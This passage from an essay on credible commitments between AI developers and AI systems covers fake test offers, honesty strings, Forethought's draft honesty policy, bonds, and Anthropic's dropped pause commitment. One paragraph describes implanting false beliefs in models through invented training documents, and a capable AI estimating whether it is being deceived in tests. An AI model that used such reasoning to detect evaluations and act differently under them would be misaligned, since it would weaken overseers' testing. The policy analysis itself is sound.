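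Simulated tests also make genuine offers less valuable to an AI. Suppose a developer makes one genuine offer for every 99 fake ones. An AI that cannot tell them apart should expect payment 1% of the time, so an offer of $4,000 is worth $40 to it. A bigger bond would make a real promise more expensive to break, but it would not help the AI identify real offers, because a forged statement can show any amount.

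A more capable AI might be harder to fool. One that does AI research inside a company needs mostly accurate knowledge of the field, including how well people can deceive AIs. It could use that knowledge to estimate whether faking the evidence for a bond would cost more than paying it. Current models are in a weaker position. Researchers can implant plausible false beliefs in them by training on tens of thousands of invented documents, and a developer could falsify the experiments an AI ran to test its own beliefs.

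Finnveden proposes that developers lie less in the situations that matter. They would not run fake versions of deals they might later want to make honestly. They would also choose an "honesty string", a piece of text that they promise to use only when telling the truth, and they would block outsiders from using it. They would compensate AIs that suffered because they helped people, especially if someone had deceived them.

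Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* sets out honesty rules for an imaginary company. Only designated administrators could place statements between honesty tags. The company would log every authorized use, and a compliance officer would publish a report each quarter. The draft allows exceptions for training data and for some safety tests, where the company would first train the model not to trust the tags. The draft is much weaker on compensation. The company would save its models' weights so that it could pay the models later, but it only "intends" to pay and sets no money aside.

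A bond would suit the tags rather well, because a deliberate lie between them is a fairly clear trigger for forfeiture and the log would show when the company had used them. An outside evaluator would have to read the log, since the compliance officer works for the company. The AI would still have to believe the bond was real, but a public bond that outsiders had discussed for years would be harder to fake than one the AI first heard of during the negotiation.

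### A promise with nothing behind it

Forethought warns that going back on an honesty policy would damage the trust it was meant to build, and recommends stating in advance how firm each commitment is and how the company could change it. Anthropic's policy on pausing shows why this matters. In 2023 the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

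Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned a promise when it became inconvenient. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped commitment. By late November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but it had competitors in 2023 too, and outsiders can't rely much on a promise that lapses when competition makes it hard to keep. The commitment covered the company's own conduct, not an agent's. No counterparty could collect damages if Anthropic broke it, so the company risked only its reputation.

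A financial stake might not have changed Anthropic's decision, since the company could have grown enough to make any fixed amount posted in 2023 insignificant. A forfeit would also have penalized a change the company believed was safer, just as it can penalize an override made for safety. A better contract would have stated the exception at the start. For example, the commitment could have ended without a forfeit once an outside evaluator confirmed that a competitor had trained a comparable model without comparable safeguards.
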